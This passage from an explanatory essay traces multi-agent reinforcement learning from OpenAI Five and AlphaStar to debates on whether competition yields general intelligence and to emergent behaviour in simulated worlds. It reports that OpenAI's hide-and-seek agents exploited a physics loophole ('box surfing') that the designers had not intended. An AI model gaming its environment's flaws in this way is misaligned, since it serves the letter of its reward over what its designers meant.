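where T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. With γ at about 0.9993 this comes to roughly three minutes. When the team extended the horizon of an already skilled agent to between 6 and 12 minutes, it played better still. Many researchers had doubted that RL could assign credit over such long periods, and this was some of the best evidence that scale could help.

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for one day. The game and the team's own code kept changing during those ten months, so the researchers developed "surgery", a set of techniques for moving a trained network into a changed game without starting again, and used it more than 20 times. They later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. It used about a fifth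 of the computing and won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five, so the repeated changes had probably held the original back.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. They played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought the items and chose which abilities to improve. The network also received the full state of the game as lists of numbers at every step, whereas a human player has to look around the map and click to find the same information.

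A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against the system, which was a better test than two games. The system won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although the human side abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. The restricted game was still far more complicated than Go, and OpenAI Five had reached a very high standard in it without studying human matches, although people had designed the reward and scripted part of its play.

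### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each plays one of three "races" with different units. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the game with fewer restrictions than OpenAI Five had in Dota 2, but relied much more on human play.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), first trained networks to imitate players in the top 22 per cent, using 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced agents ranked above 84 per cent of human players. The researchers then improved the agents with reinforcement learning, playing them against one another.

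StarCraft is full of the rock-paper-scissors cycles that can trap plain self-play. Training against all past versions equally avoids these cycles but wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar's agents instead played most often against the opponents they were least likely to beat. An agent with a chance *x* of beating an opponent met that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a higher *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. If *p* = 2 and an agent beats three past opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games respectively.

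DeepMind also trained agents whose only job was to expose weaknesses. The "league" had three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one per race, trained against themselves and against past players from the whole league.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents. Once they could beat them reliably, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy in the league and reset them to the imitation network.
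- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

An exploiter was useful if it forced the main agents to fix a flaw, even if it wasn't a good all-round player. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a game in which AlphaStar closed a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals credited this largely to the exploiters, which would have attacked through any gap.

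Over 44 days, the league grew to almost 900 saved players. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races and were rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. DeepMind had limited how quickly the agents could act, in consultation with professional players. For the final rating, AlphaStar played 30 games per race under anonymous accounts. The anonymity prevented opponents from preparing for it, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore couldn't measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly.

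DeepMind measured how much each component contributed in a smaller setup with one map, one race and a shorter training run. With main agents alone, the rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, nearly as high as the main agents' mixed training, but it led to more forgetting. Its lowest win rate against any past version was 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the mixture.

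The results for human data were more dramatic. These ratings come from the same small setup, with main agents only:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

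On this scale, an agent that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. Without human games, AlphaStar's learning method scored below that opponent, the weakest that comes with the game. RL added only 84 points to imitation when it started from the imitation network without further human guidance, but more than 600 when human play guided it throughout.

The reason is the difficulty of exploration. If an agent that fights well with ground units tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so RL trains it to go back to ground units. Using aircraft well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which an agent is very unlikely to find by chance. From human games, it can learn that such strategies exist. A much longer run from scratch might have got further, and OpenAI Five shows that hand-designed rewards can partly replace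 human games. But in the most complex game that DeepMind attempted, competition among agents was not enough by itself, which was a serious problem for the strong version of the programme.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

Wojciech Czarnecki, who also worked on AlphaStar, and his colleagues proposed a general explanation for when self-play makes progress. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), they picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because very bad players lose whatever style they try, and narrow at the top, because few strategies hold up against the best replies. It is wider in between, where many styles each beat some rivals and lose to others.

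At intermediate skill levels, a learner can cycle for a very long time through strategies that beat one another without getting stronger overall. A large and varied set of opponents prevents this, because a strategy that beats all the styles at one skill level has to be better than that level. This explanation fits AlphaStar's league well. It also suggests that imitation helped partly by starting the agents at a higher skill level, where there may be fewer such cycles.

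The paper counts chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among these "games of skill", but not rock-paper-scissors, whose strategies form a cycle with no way to become more skilled. It also shows that games with many moves can contain extremely long cycles. The account does not fully explain why AlphaGo Zero improved so smoothly without a league, although its search may have helped. It may also apply less well to the open-ended worlds that the programme's researchers hoped to build. People keep playing chess and StarCraft partly because they improve with practice, but an artificial world of competing agents need not have a single scale of skill.

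### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Later work on Go showed that a program with a very high rating can still lose to weak opponents. Starting in 2022, researchers trained adversary programs to beat KataGo, a freely available program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and is stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat the adversaries, but the adversaries won most of their games against KataGo by leading it into positions that it evaluated badly. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a large ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. A strong amateur learned this attack and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. Further training on such positions made the programs harder to beat, but researchers found new attacks.

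This is probably because self-play trains a program on positions that its own style of play produces. A weakness that neither copy exploits can survive millions of games. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to solve this problem, but the Go results suggest that a program can be better than every human in normal play and still lack an understanding that most club players have. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so outsiders couldn't check whether they had the same flaw.

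### One game each

None of these systems could carry its skill from one game to another. OpenAI had noted in the Universe post, before most of these results existed, that AlphaGo could easily beat a person at Go, but that nobody could explain the rules of a different board game to it and expect it to play. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each, so nothing learned in chess helped with shogi.

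Researchers at both companies expected the methods to apply more widely. Vinyals and colleagues mentioned personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics as areas with similar difficulties. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that their approach could solve any two-team zero-sum game that could run in hundreds of thousands of simulations at once. That is a broad class of games, but it excludes most of what people do at work, which has no fast and accurate simulator and rarely depends on beating an opponent. Even within StarCraft, DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each race.

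## The argument that competition would produce general intelligence, 2017 to 2021

In June 2017, OpenAI called worlds of competing agents "stepping stones on the path to AGI" and gave two reasons. First, opponents provide a natural curriculum, because their skill determines how difficult the world is. Second, such a world has "no stable equilibrium", so an agent is under pressure to get smarter however smart it already is.

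These reasons don't get all the way to general intelligence, since a chess program could improve for ever and still only play chess. Over the next four years, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Uber filled in much of the rest, although nobody published the whole argument in one place. It runs roughly like this:

1. An agent that learns from scratch becomes only as capable as its environment requires.
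2. People can't design enough environments by hand.
3. Agents that compete and cooperate keep creating new challenges for one another.
4. These challenges build on one another, so the agents accumulate skills instead of going round in circles.
5. An agent that maximises a simple reward will acquire whatever abilities the challenges demand.
6. Those abilities will carry over to tasks outside the simulated world.

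If all six steps hold, enough competition should eventually produce general intelligence. Supporters also pointed out that evolution, a similar process, had already produced human intelligence. Few of them would have accepted every step, and some of the best objections came from people who wanted the approach to succeed.

### Why a lone agent runs out of things to learn

Leibo and colleagues begin their 2019 manifesto with a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place 72 stones along the edge, enclosing the other 289 points, and once the player finds it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

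They thought much of their own field was in the lone player's position. Agents had learned to navigate mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests borrowed from psychology. But each new kind of skill needed a new environment, and building one takes about as much work as designing a video game. They called this bottleneck the "problem problem". OpenAI had run into it with Universe, where most of the first games had no reward function.

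The limit on a lone agent is hard to dispute if the agent starts from random weights, because everything it knows has to come from its environment. The bottleneck was real too, but rivals are not necessarily the only way around it, since a program might generate the environments instead.

### How rivals create new problems

Leibo and colleagues' solution is the *autocurriculum*, a sequence of new challenges that interacting learners create for one another. It depends on a distinction between choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out. Carrying out a choice in rock-paper-scissors takes no skill, but an agent in a simulated world that would do better to hide still has to learn the series of small movements involved in hiding.

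Suppose a prey animal can run or hide, and its predator is so clumsy that either one earns the prey 1 point, so the prey has no reason to get good at hiding. Then the predator learns to run fast. Running now earns 0 and good hiding still earns 1, which gives the prey a reason to learn to hide well. Once it does, the predator has to learn to search.

An agent is usually said to explore by deliberately trying moves that look worse than the best one it knows. Here it can explore while always choosing the move that looks best, because the world changes and its old choices stop working. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". On the small board used earlier to explain reinforcement learning, a rival might move the −5 onto the agent's usual route. The agent's estimates for that route would fall with each run until another route had the highest estimate, and the agent would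 then enter squares it had rarely visited.

This explains why an agent would give up an old solution, but it explains less well how the agent would find a complicated new one. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that useful complex behaviour is extraordinarily unlikely to arise by chance, and even less likely when several agents have to discover it together. They hope that a suitable series of challenges will let an agent learn what it could never learn in one go. AlphaStar's results later that year were discouraging on this point, because competition without training on records of human games produced only very weak players.

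An agent's own success can create new challenges, just as rivals can. In an algorithm called Malthusian reinforcement learning, successful subpopulations grow, and the crowding reduces the reward from their old behaviour. Leibo and colleagues report that this pushed agents out of poor solutions where the best single-agent methods stayed stuck.

Other challenges come from inside a group. In a shared fishery, each fisher gains by catching more. Everyone loses if the fish run out, but one fisher's restraint makes almost no difference. The group can punish those who overfish, and in one simulation some agents did learn to punish others for overusing a shared resource. But punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, so each member would rather leave it to someone else, and the group now has the problem of getting its members to enforce the rule. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one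 dilemma of this kind always creates another. If so, cooperation could supply new problems as reliably as competition does. They list as an open question whether anyone can state this property formally or test it by experiment.

### Pressure without progress

OpenAI's claim about equilibrium is too strong as a general statement. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one, if players may choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. Leibo and colleagues expect learners to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies, where the pressure to change strategy then stops. But they think chess and Go are large enough for self-play to keep finding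 new ideas.

Agents can keep changing their strategies without improving. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that rock-paper-scissors cycles can repeat for ever, even if the agents carry out their strategies a little differently each time. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the problem problem.

They also raise a more awkward difficulty, which is that nothing about the mechanism is special to humans. Other animals have had rivals for hundreds of millions of years as well, and they haven't built up one innovation on another as people have. Leibo and colleagues think the difference is our unusually long cultural memory, which keeps old solutions available and so breaks the cycles. They describe two feedback loops that might have built it up:

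- **Cumulative culture.** A growing population competes for limited resources, which encourages innovation. People copy what works, so the population grows further. A large population is also less likely to lose a skill because one master craftsman dies.
- **Self-domestication.** A growing population gives aggressive individuals more people to exploit. Groups punish them, often by death, and over generations people become more tolerant. Tolerance makes communication easier, and better communication makes it easier to organise punishment.

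This is a large concession for a manifesto about multi-agent learning, because competition supplies the novelty in this account but something else has to preserve it. Leibo and colleagues list creating such loops in a computer as an unsolved problem. They also attribute feats such as the Moon landings to whole civilisations, not to individual people. If that is right, a successful simulation might produce a capable society whose individual members were not especially intelligent.

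### Generating the world as well as the opponents

Competition can leave agents with a narrow set of skills even if they never cycle back to old strategies. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, accepts that self-play had achieved a lot in Go and Dota 2. But he argues that however long agents practise such games, they will never learn to write a poem, drive a car or carry out scientific research, because their opponents are the only part of the environment that changes.

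Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wanted an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn almost everything researchers normally design. He divided the work into three "pillars":

1. Search automatically for the architecture, the way a neural network's parts connect.
2. Learn the learning algorithm. An outer process trains a network on many tasks until the network itself becomes good at learning new ones, much as evolution produced animals that learn within a lifetime.
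3. Generate the environments, including the reward in each, and present them in a useful order.

The third had received very little research, and Clune thought it was probably the hardest. In nature, organisms become environments for other organisms. Gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, which create one for the microbes inside them. A program that imitated this would keep inventing tasks along with agents that could solve them.

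It is hard to decide which tasks the program should invent. Clune argues, following Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, that rewarding it directly for producing intelligence wouldn't work. Nobody could breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting for IQ, because they would all score zero. Clune tentatively suggests rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments find it neither too easy nor too hard and learn it faster than beginners do. He admits he doesn't have the answer and that probably none of his ideas will simply work. POET, an early attempt by his group, generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers, but it could vary only the terrain, so it could never produce a door or a game of chess.

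Clune based his general case on the history of machine learning. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for computer vision, and after 2012 learned features replaced them. He expected learning to replace the other hand-designed parts of AI systems too, and thought his approach was more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, though with "high uncertainty". He conceded that the computing power it needed didn't yet exist, which gave hand design an advantage.

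He also insisted less than some of his colleagues on starting from nothing. He suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, so that it could set tasks from textbooks or have agents imitate people in online videos. And he objected when people called his approach evolutionary, because the outer process could use other kinds of optimisation.

Clune's criticism of fixed worlds seems right, and it applies to nearly every system that had made the programme famous. His alternative replaces many design problems with one, finding a rule for judging environments. Nobody had a good rule in 2019, though one would be more useful than any number of hand-built worlds.

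### Whether a simple reward is enough

The argument also needs a learner that can acquire whatever abilities its environment requires. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest claim about this, proposing that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves about the location. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. On this view, the choice of reward matters little as long as the environment is complex enough.

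"Reward is enough", whose four authors all worked at DeepMind, treats general intelligence as the pursuit of one reward in one complex environment. It doesn't argue specifically for competition, but it counts other agents as part of that environment. An agent whose reward depends on people or animals has to learn to anticipate and influence them.

The proposal claims that the best possible behaviour in a rich environment requires intelligence, and that an agent could learn such behaviour by trial and error. The first claim is close to true by definition, because a "rich" environment here means one where success takes many abilities. Whatever collected the most pebbles on Earth, for example, would surely have to be very intelligent. The second claim is much less obvious. An agent that walks along a beach picking up pebbles gets a steady reward and may never find anything better. Silver and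 colleagues present this second claim as a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and note that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward for the final result alone. But AlphaZero also had the exact rules and a powerful search, and board games are much simpler than the physical world.

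TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the thesis as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticizes the paper for repeatedly asserting that reward is enough without giving specific evidence. Course slides from McGill University more generously call the paper "a thought experiment".

Another objection is to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues argue that one number can represent many goals by giving each a weight. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, disagree and favour a separate reward for each objective. If a kitchen robot earned 1 point for each clean plate and lost 50 for injuring someone, it would accept an injury in exchange for 51 more clean plates. A robot with separate rewards could rule out injuries before considering plates. The critics are largely concerned with safety, so even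 if they are right, a single reward might still produce a very capable agent.

Language models had made striking progress by 2021, but Silver and colleagues didn't expect text alone to be enough for general intelligence. They argued that people use language to get things done, often in situations that no collection of text covers. They thought any fixed set of data has a similar limit. For example, recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine, so an agent would have to learn that by experimenting.

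### From one world to another

An agent could become very capable in its simulated world and still be useless elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this problem in a lecture at MIT on 1 February 2018. *Ilya Sutskever*, a retrospective summary, describes how he combined self-play with *meta-learning*, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. In meta-learning, each training example is a whole task. Sutskever stressed that the main limitation was that new tasks had to resemble the training tasks. Nobody knew how to teach an agent arithmetic, reading and programming so that it could then learn chemistry.

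Self-play appealed to him because it turns computing power into training data, and the chips for neural networks were getting faster. In one OpenAI experiment, simulated wrestlers trained only to win could also keep their balance when random forces pushed them. This was transfer to a new task, but a similar one, since their opponents had also pushed them during training.

Sutskever used biology to argue that competition among agents could lead to general intelligence. Crows and apes evolved complex mental abilities separately and with very different brains, apparently because they faced similar social problems. The human brain tripled in size over two million years, and he thought this was probably because people had to deal with one another. Agents in an open-ended society might therefore learn to negotiate, understand other minds and eventually use real language. If so, and if the rapid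 improvement of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents was a guide, the agents in such a society could improve quickly once researchers got the details right.

Both conditions are uncertain. Many animals live in complicated groups without developing anything like human thought, so social life isn't sufficient. Agents that invent a language for their own world also have no reason to invent English or learn about chemistry. Clune responded to this sort of worry by saying that a truly general agent would learn quickly in the real world, including how to communicate with us. He may well be right, but he assumes that the simulated world has already produced a general agent, which is the point in dispute.

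Sutskever kept other possibilities open. When asked after the lecture about language models, which performed poorly at the time, he predicted that simply training bigger and deeper ones would bring surprising results.

### What human evolution proves

Supporters answered all of these doubts the same way, by pointing out that evolution had produced general intelligence. Clune calls evolution an "existence proof" and describes learning as much as possible automatically as "the only approach that we are certain can work".

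As an existence proof, evolution shows that a process with no foresight can produce human minds, given a planet and about four billion years. It doesn't show that competition was the crucial ingredient, that a simplified world would be enough, or that the outcome was likely. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) had examined the question of likelihood several years before the programme took off.

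They compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of those planets. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so we can't infer which case is ours from its evolution on Earth alone. This is called an *observation selection effect*.

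How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 10 people exist (heads) or 1,000 (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random person among those who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The rival approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your existence already favours tails by 100 to 1 because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel out, so heads and tails are equally likely.

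The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence isn't very hard to evolve, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to look at the details of Earth's history.

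Some of these details are encouraging. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have evolved good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants are intelligent too. Our existence didn't depend on any of these animals becoming intelligent, so the selection effect can't account for their intelligence. But they all share an early nervous system with us, and evolving that may have been the unlikely step. Slides hosted by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, also suggest that the hard step may have come later, between animals like these and humans.

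The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence required *n* "hard steps" in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the whole period *T* in which a planet can support life. Among the rare planets that complete them all, the share that does so by time *t* is approximately

$$P = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Earth had used about four-fifths of its habitable period when humans appeared. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about 21 per cent of the planets that completed them would finish that early. If it took twenty, only about 1 per cent would. Earth's history is therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps, though it is consistent with a few.

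Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection-effect objection is wholly or moderately defused, depending on which approach to self-location is correct. But their argument mainly supports the idea that engineers can build intelligent machines by some method. They doubted that computers would soon be able to repeat evolution by brute force, and thought that a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than one that imitated nature. In their view, much of the selection in nature was wasted on traits unrelated to intelligence. One of their examples is the arms race between parasites and immune systems, where each side's improvements keep forcing the other to adapt. OpenAI described the same kind of unending pressure, but this arms race has not made either side intelligent.

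## Skills that emerged in simulated worlds, 2017 to 2023

Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Uber built simulated worlds where they could test the argument directly. The two steps easiest to check by experiment were that competing agents keep creating new problems for one another, and that the skills they learn in the process are useful elsewhere.

### Simulated sumo

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, set simulated bodies against each other in four simple contests, much as Sims had done in 1994. Their agents had fixed bodies, either four-legged "ants" with 8 powered joints or humanoids with 17, and learned by RL. In sumo, an agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. In the other three contests, agents ran past each other to opposite goals, tried to get past a blocker, or took and defended penalty kicks.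 A sumo wrestler gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a loss or a draw, so it gained nothing by avoiding a fight.

A humanoid with random weights can't even stand, so it would almost never win by chance. The researchers therefore gave the agents a second reward at first, for things like staying upright and moving in the right direction, and then phased it out:

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

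Here s is the helper reward at each step and R is the result of the contest, which counts only at the last step, T. The weight α falls steadily to zero. When α is 0.25, the agent gets a quarter of the helper reward and 750 points for a win. This phase took up only 10 to 15 per cent of training, but the agents couldn't learn without it. Agents that kept the helper reward throughout also did badly. In sumo they learned only to stand up and move towards the middle of the ring.

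Once agents were rewarded only for the result, they developed more interesting behaviour that the researchers had not specifically rewarded. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. One learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. A penalty taker fooled the defender by moving quickly left and right before kicking.

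The results depended heavily on which opponents the agents trained against. Humanoids that always trained against the latest version of their opponent won only 25 per cent of their matches against wrestlers from the other training schemes. Those that trained against random versions from the more recent half of training won 63 per cent. Ants did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole of training. Bansal and colleagues suspected that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over and its rival learns nothing. Agents that trained for very long also became too specialised in beating their particular opponent.

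In the balance test mentioned in the previous section, a simulated wind pushed the humanoid wrestler. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a humanoid that had learned to walk alone lasted 179. In the strongest wind, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. But the walker had no practice at being pushed, so the test can't show that competition taught balance any better than random shoves would have.

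### Capture the Flag

DeepMind next trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game, from the screen image. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on a version of the video game Quake III Arena, with two players on each side and a new map for every match. Each side tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and can score only while its own flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The side with more captures after five minutes wins.

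A player makes 4,500 decisions in a match, so a reward for winning alone says very little about which of them were good. Agents that trained on this reward alone learned nothing. The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, but it isn't obvious how much each should count. The researchers had evolution find out. Training therefore ran at two levels:

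$$\text{inner level:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, w(\rho_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{outer level:}\quad \max_{w,\,\phi}\; P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

At the inner level, each agent learns a policy π by RL. Its reward for a game event ρ is w(ρ), where w is the agent's own table of event values. At the outer level, evolution changes these tables and settings φ, such as the learning rate, and favours agents whose teams win. Natural evolution similarly shaped what animals find painful or satisfying.

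The population had 30 agents, which mostly played with and against others of similar skill. From time to time, the system compared two agents by estimating how a team of copies of one would do against a team of copies of the other. If one was clearly weaker, the system replaced its network, reward table and settings with those of the better agent. Each copied reward and setting then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by a fifth, so a reward of 0.50 for a tag might become 0.60 or 0.40. The agent then played at least 1,000 matches before the system could replace these again.

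The reward tables changed as the agents improved. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Midway through training, the agents began to follow teammates often, but they later largely stopped, and they defended their home base more often towards the end.

After the agents had played 450,000 matches, DeepMind tested them in a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games. On maps that neither side had seen, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than a pair of agents. The agents reacted faster and hit 80 per cent of their shots, compared with 48 per cent for people. When their accuracy was reduced to human levels, they won less often, but still more often than humans did.

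Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents, which had stopped learning and kept taking the same routes. On a single fixed map, the testers studied these routes for six hours, drawing maps and talking to each other as they played, and could then win consistently. When the map changed for every match, they won only 25 per cent of the time, even after twelve hours of practice.

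This was one of the clearest successes of the multi-agent programme, because it combined learning within a lifetime with evolution across a population. The agents' skills carried over to new maps, teammates and team sizes. Jaderberg and colleagues thought the method should suit many other multi-agent systems, but found it hard to keep the population diverse. They did not test whether the agents could play any other game.

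### Crowding, niches and generated obstacle courses

Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of crowding described in the previous section. They spread several populations across "islands". Agents learned by RL within each episode, and between episodes each population grew on islands where its members had earned high rewards and shrank where they had earned low ones. In worlds where specialists could earn more, different populations took up different roles, and did so more readily than agents trained by ordinary self-play. However, the researchers had designed these worlds to reward specialising, so the experiments show that crowding can help agents find niches, but not that it can keep creating new ones indefinitely.

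OpenAI's Neural MMO, also from 2019, took its design from online games with thousands of players. Up to 128 agents lived on each map, where they could attack one another and had to find water and food, which ran out and grew back slowly. Their only reward was one point for every moment they stayed alive, which is about as close to natural selection as an RL reward can get. Agents explored more of the map when there were more of them. When there were more populations, each settled in its own area to avoid the others. When OpenAI put agents from different worlds on the same map, those from more crowded worlds consistently did better. These were sensible responses to crowding, but they were still forms of foraging and fighting on a grid. The project continued as open-source software, and its developers later ran public competitions on it.

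Uber's POET (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on changing obstacle courses, without rival agents. Each walker had its own course, and an evolutionary algorithm improved the walker. At intervals, POET altered existing courses to make new ones with different gaps, stumps and slopes. It kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, preferring the most unusual. It also tried walkers on one another's courses and replaced a course's walker whenever another did better there. In one case, a walker that had learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knee moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. It then returned to the flat course and walked much faster. POET solved courses that the same evolutionary algorithm couldn't solve by training walkers on them directly. A 2020 version could generate a wider range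 of terrain.

### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment of the period was OpenAI's hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competing agents would produce an autocurriculum in a world with realistic physics. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, rooms, two ramps and between three and nine boxes. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

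An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. In each of the other 144 steps, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. If a hider was visible in 44 of those steps, each hider's total was 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker's was −56. Apart from a penalty for leaving the arena, there was no other reward, not even for touching a box or a ramp.

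The agents learned by PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and went through six phases:

| Phase | What the agents learned | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | At the start |
| 2. Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | After about 25 million episodes |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of a fort | About 75 million episodes later |
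| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 10 million episodes later |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | After 380 million episodes in total |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later still |

The researchers expected the fourth phase to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. Surfing was possible because the simulation let an agent push itself in any direction even when it wasn't touching the ground, and if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. The agents found and used this loophole without help, and the hiders then had to learn a defence against it.

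The hiders also learned to divide the work, often fetching different boxes when building a fort. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes during preparation than a hider working alone, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

This is good evidence that competitors can give one another new problems for several rounds, and that each solution can build on the last. However, in a test of how training scaled, the standard set-up needed 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion time steps) to reach the fourth phase, which took 34 hours with many simulations running at once. Runs that used a quarter or less of the standard amount of data per update never reached that phase.

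The sequence also depended on choices that the researchers had made:

- **The layout had to vary.** With random walls and rooms, all six phases appeared. Without walls, there were four, or only two if a single hider played against a single seeker.
- **The agents had help with perception.** They received the positions, speeds and sizes of visible objects as numbers, so they didn't have to learn to see.
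- **The critic saw everything.** As in MADDPG, the critic used information during training that the agents didn't have. Without this, training with the same computing budget never got past the use of ramps.
- **Small rule changes mattered.** The number of long boxes and the rules for locking could greatly increase the amount of practice needed.

In another game the researchers tried, hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food. During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Again, the researchers hadn't thought of this solution. They had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

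Baker and colleagues also compared competition with *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards an agent for exploring. In the version they mainly used, the agent's reward shrank each time it returned to a situation it had already seen. This worked well when a situation was defined only by where the boxes were, because the agent could get more reward only by moving them. When the definition included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agent moved boxes much less, since almost any movement counted as new. This method therefore requires someone to decide what is worth exploring, which competition does not. OpenAI concluded that competition would be a better source of useful skills as simulated worlds became more complex.

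### What the hide-and-seek agents could do elsewhere

The team then designed five tests in the same kind of world, with the same controls. For each test, they took a trained hide-and-seek agent, replaced the last layer of its networks and trained it further on a new task. In the counting test, they kept the agent's network fixed and trained only a small added network. They compared the hide-and-seek agent with one trained by intrinsic motivation and one that started from random weights.

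| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the intrinsically motivated agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
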